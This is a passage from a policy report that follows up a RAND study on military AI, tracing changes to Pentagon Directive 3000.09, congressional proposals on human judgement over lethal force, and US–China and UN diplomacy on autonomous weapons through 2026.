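RAND's European researchers have since written about similar topics with British needs in mind. *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, by Black, Eken and colleagues, covers the opportunities of military AI as well as its risks. *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (Black, 2025) compares AI to the combustion engine and expects it to affect every area of human activity, including war. Morgan and colleagues had been less sure that AI was about to transform warfare. Black's piece, though, is a three-page article, not a study based on interviews and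 a survey.

### American policy since the study

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. Among other things, they require that a person can switch off a system that goes wrong. Morgan and colleagues similarly wanted an override on every weapon. According to Undark, the principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body that held public listening sessions and proposed them in 2019. The resemblance doesn't prove that the Board used RAND's work, since many people would recommend an off switch. In 2023, Undark judged that the Pentagon's overall AI guidelines were still "much more talk than walk".

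Directive 3000.09 has changed more slowly than the technology. Morgan and colleagues called it the world's most advanced public policy on autonomous weapons. One of its main safeguards is a review by senior officials that certain autonomous weapons must pass, but in 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

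The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that it had grown from 15 pages to 24, with new ethical principles and a flowchart for officials, but still did not ban any weapons. An official told the U.S. Department of Defense's news service that the update was "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, whose survey experiment RAND had built on, was in charge of the revision, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. His role connects the revision to the same field of research but does not show that the RAND report influenced it.

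The Pentagon has done little of what Morgan and colleagues advised on transparency. DefenseScoop (2023) reported in October that the department had stayed quiet after months of questions about its reviews of autonomous weapons. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department still disclosed little about how it applied the directive.

Directive 3000.09 is now due to change again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and requires the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego objected that a rapid rewrite could endanger US troops and allies. He wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing, sped up deployment or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The order to rewrite the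 directive does not in itself weaken the safeguards, but Morgan and colleagues expected competition to produce this pressure for speed.

Some in Congress want to put parts of the existing policy into law. A Senate panel approved provisions that would require human judgement over lethal force and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. NOTUS noted that the text does not specify what the human judgement would consist of. RAND had already found the same vagueness in the directive's word "appropriate".

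Relations with technology companies have also remained difficult. Morgan and colleagues saw Google's withdrawal from Maven as a sign that the government needed to regain trust. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's measures against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercive action. Anthropic had refused to remove contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. This time the dispute was with a supplier's management, and the Pentagon applied pressure even though RAND had advised discussion.

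The military has gone furthest in preparing its forces. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command was still being set up in December, when an internal memo set deadlines for the next steps (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

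### Diplomacy since the study

The forecast that states would not soon agree on a ban has held for eight years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the members of the CCW extended their talks to 2028, promising to "elaborate" a possible accord but not committing to binding rules. Austria and Brazil, which had pushed for negotiations in August 2018, were among seven countries that pushed for them again. The convention works by consensus, so one state can stop an agreement. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while activists also blamed the United States.

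Morgan and colleagues had noted that several European governments preferred a political declaration, which would be easier to agree on than a treaty but impossible to enforce. The United States launched one on responsible military AI at The Hague in February 2023. Even that declaration, according to Undark, left out an earlier version's statement that humans should retain control over nuclear weapons.

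China's conduct has been close to what the RAND team described. China abstained in a 2023 UN vote on autonomous weapons, in which 164 countries voted in favour and five against. Breaking Defense noted that China still used its narrow definition, which counts a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can oversee it or shut it off. In September 2024 China also declined to sign a nonbinding plan agreed at a summit in Seoul, which called for human control over nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

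Two months later, President Xi Jinping agreed to much the same principle with President Biden. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the White House and the Chinese government both recorded it in writing. This gives some support to the advice to try bilateral talks as well as UN forums. Russia has been less promising. During a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations put human control first but said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

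The United States and China have continued to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

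That commitment appears weaker than the one on nuclear weapons. Bessent described it in a CNBC interview after returning from Shenzhen, AsiaOne reported, whereas both governments put the nuclear commitment in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither side had explained how it would work. Morgan and colleagues had proposed practical measures, such as shared safety standards and testing, but Bessent mentioned neither. He also spoke at times only of "major" military operations, so a single missile that chooses its own target might fall outside the agreement.
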